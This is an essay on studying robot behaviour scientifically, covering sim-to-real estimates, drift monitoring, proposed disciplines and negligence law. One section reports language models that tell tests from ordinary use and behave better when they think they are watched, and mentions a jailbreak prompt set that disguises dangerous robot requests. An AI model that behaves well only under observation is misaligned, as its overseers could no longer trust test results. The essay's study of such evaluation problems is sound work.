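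The best way to correct for a simulator's errors is to combine many simulated trials with a few physical ones. Suppose a policy succeeds in 82 per cent of 1,000 simulated trials. The investigator also runs the physical robot in 50 of those scenes, where it succeeds in 74 per cent, compared with 84 per cent in simulation. Subtracting this 10-point difference from the original 82 per cent gives an estimate of 72 per cent for the physical robot. Each kind of behaviour needs its own correction, because a simulator that overestimates success by 10 points may be wrong about spills by a different amount.

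### Two robots of the same model

Robots from one production line can run identical software on slightly different bodies. If a fixed camera points one degree to the side of where the software assumes, the robot will misplace a glass 80 centimetres away by 1.4 centimetres. A gripper that opens to 8 centimetres has only half a centimetre to spare on each side of a glass 7 centimetres wide, so it will hit the rim. A second camera on the wrist can prevent this by showing the hand and the glass together, which lets the policy correct the hand's path as it approaches. Wear also creates differences between robots by loosening gears and smoothing finger pads. Smoother pads lower μ, so the glass can slip again.

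Researchers seldom publish how much robots of the same model differ, perhaps because few laboratories own enough of them. The nearest evidence comes from deliberate changes to the setup. When Majumdar and colleagues altered the height of a table by a few centimetres, a policy's success rate fell from about 65 to about 10 per cent. Bolting the arm a few centimetres too low would have much the same effect on the setup. That would be an extreme installation error, so the result shows how sensitive a policy can be but doesn't measure how much ordinary units vary.

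Testing one robot at length cannot make up for differences between robots of the same model. Suppose the true success rates of individual robots average 80 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8 points. An investigator who runs 100 trials on one robot will typically miss the model's average by about 9 points. Running 1,000 trials reduces the error only to about 8 points, because the extra trials just measure that one robot more exactly. Dividing 100 trials equally among five robots reduces the typical error to about 5 points.

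Owners can recalibrate the cameras and joints, and they may soon be able to retrain the policy as well. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a model that runs on board the robot and can adapt to a completely new body with a few hours of data. If owners used this method to fit the policy to each robot, the robots would probably perform more alike. But each would then have its own policy, so a finding about one would need to be checked on the others.

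### What 96 per cent means in another factory

A robot in a new building may meet stimuli that were rare or absent in its training. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced what Google DeepMind calls its most capable vision-language-action model. The model's best-known result comes from two working Mercedes-Benz production lines, at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. Humanoid Apollo 2 robots sorted loose metal brackets into containers there with a 96 per cent success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). A second model tracked the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

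The result shows that this system can do a job on a real production line, but it offers very little basis for predicting the success rate at a third factory. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) noted that Google had not disclosed the number of trials, how long they lasted or the pace of the line. The number of trials matters because a score of 96 per cent would be compatible with a true rate of 80 per cent if it came from 25 trials, but not if it came from 2,500. Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* (2026) added that Google had neither disclosed how often people had to help nor published a comparison with human workers.

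A manager elsewhere would also need to know what counted as a success. If the figure is for single brackets and a container holds ten, the robot would fill only about 66 per cent of containers without a mistake, assuming its mistakes are independent. At one bracket every 30 seconds, somebody would have to deal with about 38 failures in an eight-hour shift.

Even with all these details, the test covers two factories that belong to one company, and the companies involved chose which factories to test. Google could publish a separate figure for each plant, so that readers could see how well one would have predicted the other.

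An earlier model shows how much a change of layout can matter. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's figures for an Apollo robot picking things up. It succeeded 76.3 per cent of the time from a shelf, 68.4 per cent from a table and 45.7 per cent from the floor. Someone planning a new workplace can use such a breakdown. If *q*(*c*) is the share of the work there that involves condition *c*, the predicted success rate is

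Σ<sub>c</sub> *q*(*c*) × (success rate under condition *c*).

For a warehouse with half its bins on shelves and half on the floor, this gives 61 per cent. The calculation assumes that the warehouse shelves are like the laboratory ones, which might be untrue if the warehouse is darker. With only an overall figure, such as 96 per cent, readers could not adjust for the mix of bins at all.

To find out which conditions to break the results down by, NVIDIA varies many features of simulated scenes at once and calculates which ones are linked to failure. If half the scenes are dim and 80 per cent of the failures happen in them, the robot fails four times as often in dim scenes as in bright ones. This takes far less work than testing every condition separately, and because the experimenter sets the lighting at random, some other feature is unlikely to explain the link. The manager could then measure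 the light in the new building first. A short trial on site is still necessary because the method can only find features that the simulator's designers thought to vary.

### Updates, retraining and drift

Findings about robots can go out of date when their software changes. The success rates for shelves and floors come from Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind announced in July. By November the company had released version 2.5 and reported success rates 30 to 100 per cent higher, depending on the task, in laboratory tests of more than 200 tasks. The new model may still be worst at picking things up from the floor, but researchers would have to test it to find out.

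Retraining can change a robot's behaviour a great deal while leaving a summary figure almost where it was. Peng and colleagues tested π<sub>0.5</sub> before and after training it on safe demonstrations. The last row of this table follows from multiplying the two above it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the robot engaged with the objects | 41% | 84% |
| Violations, as a share of those trials | 54% | 21% |
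| Violations, as a share of all trials | 22% | 18% |

After retraining, the robot acted twice as often and much more carefully. The last row shows only a slight improvement in safety because the robot had previously avoided violations mostly by doing nothing. A rule such as "it usually leaves the cups alone" would no longer have been accurate after the retraining.

To catch such changes, an investigator can repeat the same trials at regular intervals. Suppose a robot normally succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and its owner runs 40 standard trials a week and investigates if ten or more fail. The owner will get a false alarm about once in 200 weeks. If the success rate drops to 70 per cent, the owner has an 80 per cent chance of noticing in the first week. If it drops only to 85 per cent, the chance of noticing in any one week is about 7 per cent.

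Factories have long dealt with small, lasting changes by keeping a running total. Let *f*<sub>t</sub> be the number of failures in week *t*, and update the total *C* by

*C*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *C*<sub>t−1</sub> + *f*<sub>t</sub> − 5).

At 90 per cent success the robot fails about four times a week, so the total, *C*, tends to stay near zero. At 85 per cent it fails about six times a week, and *C* rises by one a week on average. An owner who investigates when *C* reaches 10 would detect the drop after roughly ten weeks.

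An alarm does not identify the cause. The shirt-folding policy that failed eight times in a row after the laboratory was rearranged had not changed. Keeping a copy of the old software helps to narrow down the cause. If the old and new versions both do worse than the old one used to, the room or the hardware has probably changed. If only the new version does worse, the update is the more likely cause. Tests also lose value with time. Developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and NVIDIA warns that a fixed benchmark can hardly distinguish between policies once they all score above 90 per cent. Keeping some of the trials secret slows this loss.

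A robot that learns on the job is harder to test because it also learns from the test. The investigator can save a copy of the policy and test the copy with learning switched off. The results then describe the robot as it was when the copy was made, so the owner has to decide how soon to make another.

### Robots that respond to being tested

Nestor 10 spoiled Calvin's experiments by working out what she was looking for. Researchers have found that language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, because tests tend to be artificial in recognisable ways. Some models have written in their reasoning that a situation is probably a test, and some have behaved better when they treated it as one.

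A machine can behave differently during a test without any intent to deceive. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test from readings such as the position of the steering wheel, and to run their pollution controls fully only during the test. Engineers wrote that rule on purpose, but a learned policy could pick up a similar one by accident if the signs of a test were common in its training data. Suppose developers collect most of their demonstrations on a table where tape marks the objects' positions. The robot may then perform best where it sees the tape, and tests on that table will overstate how well it performs elsewhere, for the same reason that tests in a simulator can.

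Nobody appears to have shown that a physical robot with a learned policy recognises tests and behaves differently as a result. In Majumdar and colleagues' trials, a person standing nearby made little difference to how often the robot grasped its object. This is mildly reassuring about the effect of observers, but a bystander is only one possible sign of a test, and the robot could have moved more cautiously without its success rate changing.

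The concern is more realistic where a language model makes the robot's decisions. With Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred prompts that disguise dangerous requests to a robot as normal ones. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for an older robotics model, and points out that the higher score is not for Gemini Robotics 2.5 itself. If Argon could recognise the style of such prompts, it might resist them more reliably than it would resist the same request from a child in a kitchen. There is no evidence that it did recognise them, but the score alone is not enough to rule this out.

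An investigator can look for the effect by keeping the task the same and removing the signs of a test one at a time, first the tape and then the engineer. Comparing the results with recordings from ordinary use would be a stronger check, provided the owner records all the time, so that recording is not itself a sign that someone is watching.

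## Competing proposals for a discipline and what stands in their way

It is not obvious who would design these comparisons and interpret the recordings. A psychologist knows how to run a controlled experiment, a roboticist knows the machine, and the owner has the kitchen where the robot is used. Several groups of researchers have proposed a discipline for such work since 2004, but some want to study robots and others want to study the people who live with them. Both kinds of study have been called "robopsychology".

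### Psychologists' definitions

In 2004 Libin and Libin distinguished two terms. *Robotic psychology* was to study "individual differences in people's interactions with various robots", along with the diversity of the robots themselves. A researcher might ask why one patient enjoys a mechanical cat and another finds it unpleasant. *Robopsychology* was to be "a systematic study of compatibility between people and artificial creatures". It would also examine the psychological mechanisms that animate a machine and give it what they called a "personality". This second part could mean finding out either what makes a robot act consistently or what makes people see a character in it, as the psychology students did with the Lego robot's round eyes.

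In May 2022 a group of psychologists checked whether their profession already had a sub-discipline or interest group for either subject. They collected names from the divisions of the American Psychological Association, the sections of a large journal, and the titles in a database of nearly 2,300 journals. The final list of 127 names included aviation psychology and reading psychology, but none mentioned robots. Three journals in the database had "robot" in their titles, but the group judged that none of them represented a branch of psychology.

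This counts labels, so child psychology and paediatric psychology appear as two entries, while a laboratory that studied robots under the heading of cognitive science would not appear. The result shows that psychologists had not organised a branch around robots, although the group acknowledged a good deal of scattered research.

The group proposed to fill the gap with "the psychology of, for, and by robots, robotics, and artificial intelligence". The psychology *of* robots would cover people's views of them and the effects of meeting them. Psychology *for* robots would help designers, and psychology *by* robots would cover changes in psychology itself, perhaps including AI systems that take part in the research. Although the group meant to include robots as subjects, none of the three parts, as explained, clearly covers the question of when the table-clearing robot will leave the glasses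 behind.

The LIT Robopsychology Lab in Linz, Austria, uses the name "robopsychology" mainly for research on people. Its researchers survey people in the laboratory and in the field, analyse the results with statistical methods from psychology and the social sciences, and prefer study designs that can test cause and effect.

People's reactions still matter to anyone who studies the robot, because they can change what it senses. If the family loses two glasses and starts clearing the rest by hand, the robot will sense a table without glasses. An investigator who didn't know this might conclude that a software update had fixed the fault.

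### "Machine behaviour"

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest proposal for studying the machines themselves. Its 23 authors include roboticists, economists, political scientists and biologists. They start from Herbert Simon's question, in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, of whether there could be a science of artificial things as there is of natural ones. They propose studying intelligent machines as actors with their own patterns of behaviour, the way ethologists study animals.

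They give three reasons. Algorithms already rank news, set prices, decide on loans and drive cars. Many of these systems are so complex that even someone with the source code may be unable to predict their output. And because the systems are common and complex, their effects on people are hard to foresee. The second reason is the most important for robots, since it would apply even if only one robot existed.

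Rahwan and colleagues organise the research around four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology. Tinbergen asked what mechanism produces a behaviour, how the individual animal develops it, what function it serves, and how it evolved. A full explanation of a bird's song, for example, includes both what the bird learned and the history of its species. The table gives their answers for a driverless car and applies the same questions to the robot arm that took the ketchup when asked for the milk.

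| Question | Driverless car | Arm that takes the ketchup |
|---|---|---|
| What mechanism produces the behaviour? | The driving policy, plus how well the car detects objects and how accurately it steers | The scene has more influence on the choice than the word "milk" |
| How did this machine develop it? | Through programming, new hardware, training and later updates | Probably through demonstrations in which each scene had only one target |
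| What function does it serve? | A car that puts its own passengers first may sell better | Going by the scene is enough to pass the usual tests |
| How did it evolve? | Companies reuse software libraries and training data | Possibly through a habit, common among researchers, of recording one task per scene |

Each row calls for a different investigation. A researcher would alter the arm's internal activity to test the mechanism, and retrain it on more varied demonstrations to test the account of its development. To study function, the researcher would find out which tests developers use to decide what to release. Rahwan and colleagues wrote that computer scientists had made good progress with mechanism and development but paid less attention to the other two.

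The question about function suggests why such an obvious fault could last. The policies that Jiang and colleagues tested nearly always succeeded with the original instructions, so a developer who tried only those would have found nothing wrong. If the developer repaired one policy and kept the same tests, the fault could easily return in the next.

The comparison with evolution is looser, as Rahwan and colleagues admit. Most animals inherit their genes once, from two parents, and nobody designs them, whereas a company can change one car's behaviour and copy the change to millions of others in a single update. Patents may also stop a useful behaviour from spreading, which has no parallel in animal evolution.

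They also distinguish two ways to study individual machines. A *within-machine* comparison tests one machine in different conditions. A *between-machine* comparison tests different machines in the same condition, for instance to see how various driverless cars overtake. Suppose robot A succeeds in clearing the table 90 per cent of the time in bright light and 60 per cent in dim light, while robot B manages 75 per cent in both. A researcher who compared the two only in bright light would recommend A, even to a family that eats in dim light. Testing only A in both kinds of light would show that it does worse in dim light, but not that B was the better choice for that family. The perturbation studies by Higham, Morgan and their colleagues avoid both mistakes because they vary both the conditions and the policies.

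Rahwan and colleagues also want to study groups of machines, and machines mixed with people. Most of their examples are programs that trade shares, choose advertisements or match couples. A researcher can often run such a program thousands of times without wearing it out or having to put objects back in place. Their paper therefore offers little help with the practical problems of physical robots, such as restoring the starting conditions, deciding what counts as a success, or telling the effects of a policy from those of a loose gripper.

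### Behavioural science for language-model agents

In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) build on that proposal. They mostly study *agents*, which are language models equipped with memory, planning and tools. They contrast explaining a model from its internal structure with observing an agent in a situation, changing something, and predicting what the agent will do. They consider the two approaches complementary, and compare the model's role in an agent's behaviour to the brain's role in a person's actions.

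One proposal sorts the influences on an agent into its own traits, the rules and customs of its surroundings, and the feedback it receives. In one experiment it describes, a language model playing an economic game became much more generous when told that a third party would observe its choices. The stimulus was a sentence that the researchers could add or remove without changing anything else.

One of their suggestions could be valuable for robots. They ask whether researchers could define a "behavioral entropy" to measure how unpredictable an agent is, and separate the different sources of that unpredictability. They don't give a formula, but information theory has a standard one. If an agent takes action *a* with probability *p*(*a*), its entropy in bits is

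*H*(*A*) = −Σ<sub>a</sub> *p*(*a*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*a*).

A robot that picks up the glass half the time scores 1 bit, the highest possible score for two outcomes. Now suppose that it always picks up the glass at breakfast and never at dinner. Over equal numbers of breakfasts and dinners it still scores 1 bit, but for somebody who knows which meal it is, the entropy is zero. A second robot that chose at random at every meal would score 1 bit either way. If *C* stands for the conditions that the investigator knows, then

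*H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *C*)

measures how much those conditions help to predict the action. It is 1 bit for the first robot and zero for the second. Investigators could use it to compare rival lists of relevant stimuli, provided they had enough trials to estimate the probabilities. It measures predictability only, so a robot that broke every glass would have an entropy of zero.

Zhang and colleagues say that their core questions also apply to embodied systems, but nearly all their evidence comes from text. They describe training as the source of an agent's abilities, rewards as its motivation, and prompts as the trigger for its behaviour. For a robot in a kitchen, a wet glass or a shadow can affect the outcome as much as a prompt, and researchers can't reset the glass as exactly as they can a conversation. Cherep and colleagues also emphasise software in their call for behavioural tests.

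### Obstacles to a profession

Robopsychologists who accepted all these proposals would still need access to robots. Companies keep much of their code and training data secret, so outsiders often see only inputs and outputs, and sometimes only a percentage figure, as with Google's factory trials.

Open policies help with this by giving different researchers a common subject to build on. Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π<sub>0.5</sub>, has published the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, so other people can run it. Higham, Morgan, Sawada, Jiang and Peng, each with colleagues, experimented on it in 2026. But several of these groups first trained it further on their own tasks, so two papers about π<sub>0.5</sub> may describe different policies.

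Researchers who study closed systems may also face legal risks. Rahwan and colleagues were thinking mainly of online platforms, where a researcher may need fake accounts to see how an algorithm treats different people. This can violate the platform's terms of service, and the company may sue if the findings damage its reputation. In 2019 it was also unclear whether such a violation could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking law. The Supreme Court interpreted the act more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, which reduces the danger of prosecution but does not stop a company from suing for breach of contract. A robot's owner can test it without a fake account, for example by pulling down a blind, but if the robot depends on the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer could forbid such tests in the contract or disconnect the robot.

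Physical trials are slow as well. Suppose each takes three minutes, including putting everything back. Testing five policies in 41 set-ups, with 20 trials per policy in each set-up, means 4,100 trials, or about 26 eight-hour days. An update in the fifth week could make some results out of date before the researcher had finished.

Sharing equipment spreads the cost. Since 2017 the Robotarium at Georgia Tech has let researchers elsewhere upload programs, run them on its small wheeled robots, and get the data back. In RoboArena, a 2025 project, evaluators at seven institutions compared pairs of policies on the same type of robot arm without knowing which policy was which. The evaluators chose their own tasks, which gave far more variety than one laboratory could offer. RoboArena mainly produces a ranking, but a robopsychologist would also want to know why one policy lost.

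Most people who study machines also built them. Rahwan and colleagues point out that these builders focus on whether a machine does its job. Builders also have a stake in the answer, especially if they are about to sell the machine. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that universities and public funding agencies support large, neutral studies. RoboArena's blind comparisons are a cheaper safeguard against bias.

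Training is split between departments. Behavioural scientists often have the training in experimental method that engineers lack, but they are less able to judge whether an AI technique suits a problem. With the robot arm that took the ketchup, a psychologist would probably think to keep the scene fixed and change the word, but might not know to ask whether each scene in the training data had only one task. An engineer might know this about the data but never try other words. The laboratory in Linz tries to connect technical degree programmes with those in the human and social sciences. The exercises by Carbajal and by De Leeuw and Livingston show that teachers can also include some robot observation in an ordinary course, though a single exercise is far too little to qualify a student in the field.

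AI researchers also earn recognition mainly by improving performance. Everyone understands the result when a success rate rises from 70 to 80 per cent, but a researcher who explains the remaining failures may have nothing to put on a leaderboard. Rahwan and colleagues note that methods for maximising performance are poorly suited to observing behaviour. Explanation can still be rewarded when it points to a repair, as Jiang and colleagues' diagnosis does.

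Finally, people who do related work have trouble finding each other. Konolige used "robot psychology" to mean analysing the design of a robot's reasoning. Gallagher used the phrase in 2013 for a robot's understanding of its own beliefs and desires, and Nitsch and Popp used it in 2014 for robots that can predict what humans intend. Some researchers whose experiments are closest to robopsychology call their work evaluation, robustness testing or red teaming. A student who searched only for "robopsychology" would find surveys of people and a case study of a chatbot, but miss Kress-Gazit and colleagues' careful trials with robot arms.

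### Is this only engineering testing?

An engineer could fairly object that most of this work is test engineering under a new name. Engineers have always tested machines under different conditions, recorded the failures and looked for causes.

The usual reply is that engineers test whether a machine does what its designers intended, while a behavioural science also describes behaviour that nobody intended. For example, an acceptance test for Akanyeti and colleagues' ball-following robot would check whether it reached the orange ball, but no specification would have mentioned its tendency to steer away from green ones.

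That reply is too hard on engineers, who also look for unintended behaviour. Peng and colleagues checked whether robots broke safety rules while completing their tasks, and Majumdar and colleagues forecast policies' failures under conditions that training had not prepared them for. But both groups decided beforehand what would count as bad, so they would not have recorded a harmless habit, such as always taking the left-hand glass first. That habit could matter later if someone put a hot pan on the left.

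*Explorative Experiments in Autonomous Robotics* makes a better argument for changing practice. It starts from the difficulty of predicting how autonomous robots will perform in real settings. It argues that the present method of trial and error is inadequate for unknown settings and that roboticists need new forms of experiment. Testing against a fixed list of requirements is not enough in such settings, because nobody can write a complete list in advance.

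Robopsychology uses standard engineering methods, such as controlled trials, perturbations and failure records, and an engineer could do the work. The objection that it is just another name for testing is therefore right about the methods, but it overlooks a difference in aim. A product test serves to decide whether to ship that product. Its results become part of a science only if they help predict what another robot, or the same robot after retraining, will do. If findings about robots never carried over in this way, the objection would be correct.

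### When harm is foreseeable

Courts may also need such predictions. Rahwan and colleagues compare a machine to a dog. If a dog bites someone, the law holds the owner responsible, not the dog, but it is still useful to know when dogs bite. That knowledge can decide a negligence case in American law, because a defendant is generally liable only for harm that was foreseeable.

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Journal of Tort Law), explains that an injured person has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused an injury, and that the link between the two was close enough, which lawyers call *proximate cause*. Most state courts consider foreseeability when deciding duty, which is a question for the judge. Juries consider it again when deciding breach and proximate cause.

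For a breach, nobody has to have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu repeats an example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Both were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers. What counts is how likely harm was, how severe it could be, and what precautions were available. Judge Learned Hand put these factors into a formula in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

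*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss.

Suppose that a $3 light filter would stop the table-clearing robot from knocking over glasses in low sun. If one robot in 10,000 will otherwise cause a $50,000 injury during its working life, *P* × *L* is $5 and the maker should have fitted the filter. If the figure is one in 50,000, *P* × *L* is $1, less than the filter costs. Courts seldom have such neat numbers, but a robopsychologist could help estimate *P* without waiting for injuries, by measuring how often the robot knocks over glasses, and in what light, and combining that with records of how often broken glass hurts people.

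Some lawyers doubt that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, can cope with autonomous robots. In *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, Karnow (2013) treated foreseeability as central to tort liability. He suggested that negligence and strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, would probably not be enough to hold the sellers and users of autonomous robots liable. He excluded the drones of the time because they did not meet his definition of autonomous. Rachum-Twaig (2020) likewise argued that existing law was inadequate for robots whose actions are "almost inherently unforeseeable". But in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2020) rejected the growing consensus that robots would pose formidable problems for negligence law.

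Abungu replies to the doubters that developers largely create the unpredictability themselves. They choose to use complex models, because these perform better, and to let them act without supervision. He argues that it would be unfair if developers could then escape liability on the grounds that nobody can predict the result. His article deals with highly autonomous AI agents that injure people, such as one that turns on an electric stove while the resident is asleep.

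Abungu's main proposal concerns how judges decide whether a developer owed a duty. In states such as New York, they look closely at the facts of each case. He imagines a hospital where an AI agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated that exact error, and might win before a jury heard the case. Abungu wants judges to ask only whether the case involves a personal injury from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of the agent, where *misalignment* means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. If it does, they would treat the harm as foreseeable and let the case proceed. He would leave the rules on breach and proximate cause as they are, so a careful developer could still win.

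The argument is weaker for robots in one respect. Abungu mentions decision trees and rule-based systems as more transparent alternatives, but a developer may have no such system that can fold a shirt from camera images, and may have to choose between an opaque robot and no robot. Much of the argument still applies, because the developer decides whether to sell the robot, where people may use it and how much to test it first.

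The two sides also have different predictions in mind. It may be impossible to predict which glass a robot will drop or when, but a manufacturer with 10,000 robots in use, each of which drops one glass in 1,000, can be nearly certain that at least one will break a glass this week. Since a jury deciding on breach considers the general risk, a reliable failure rate could be enough to make the harm foreseeable, even if nobody can predict the individual mistakes.

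Manufacturers have mixed reasons to support robopsychology. A published finding that a robot misses glasses in low sun would help an injured customer prove that the maker knew of the danger, so a cautious legal department might prefer not to commission the study. But ignorance is an unreliable defence, because courts also ask what the defendant should have known. A maker that had never tested its robot in evening light could still lose if the jury thought a reasonable maker would have done so.
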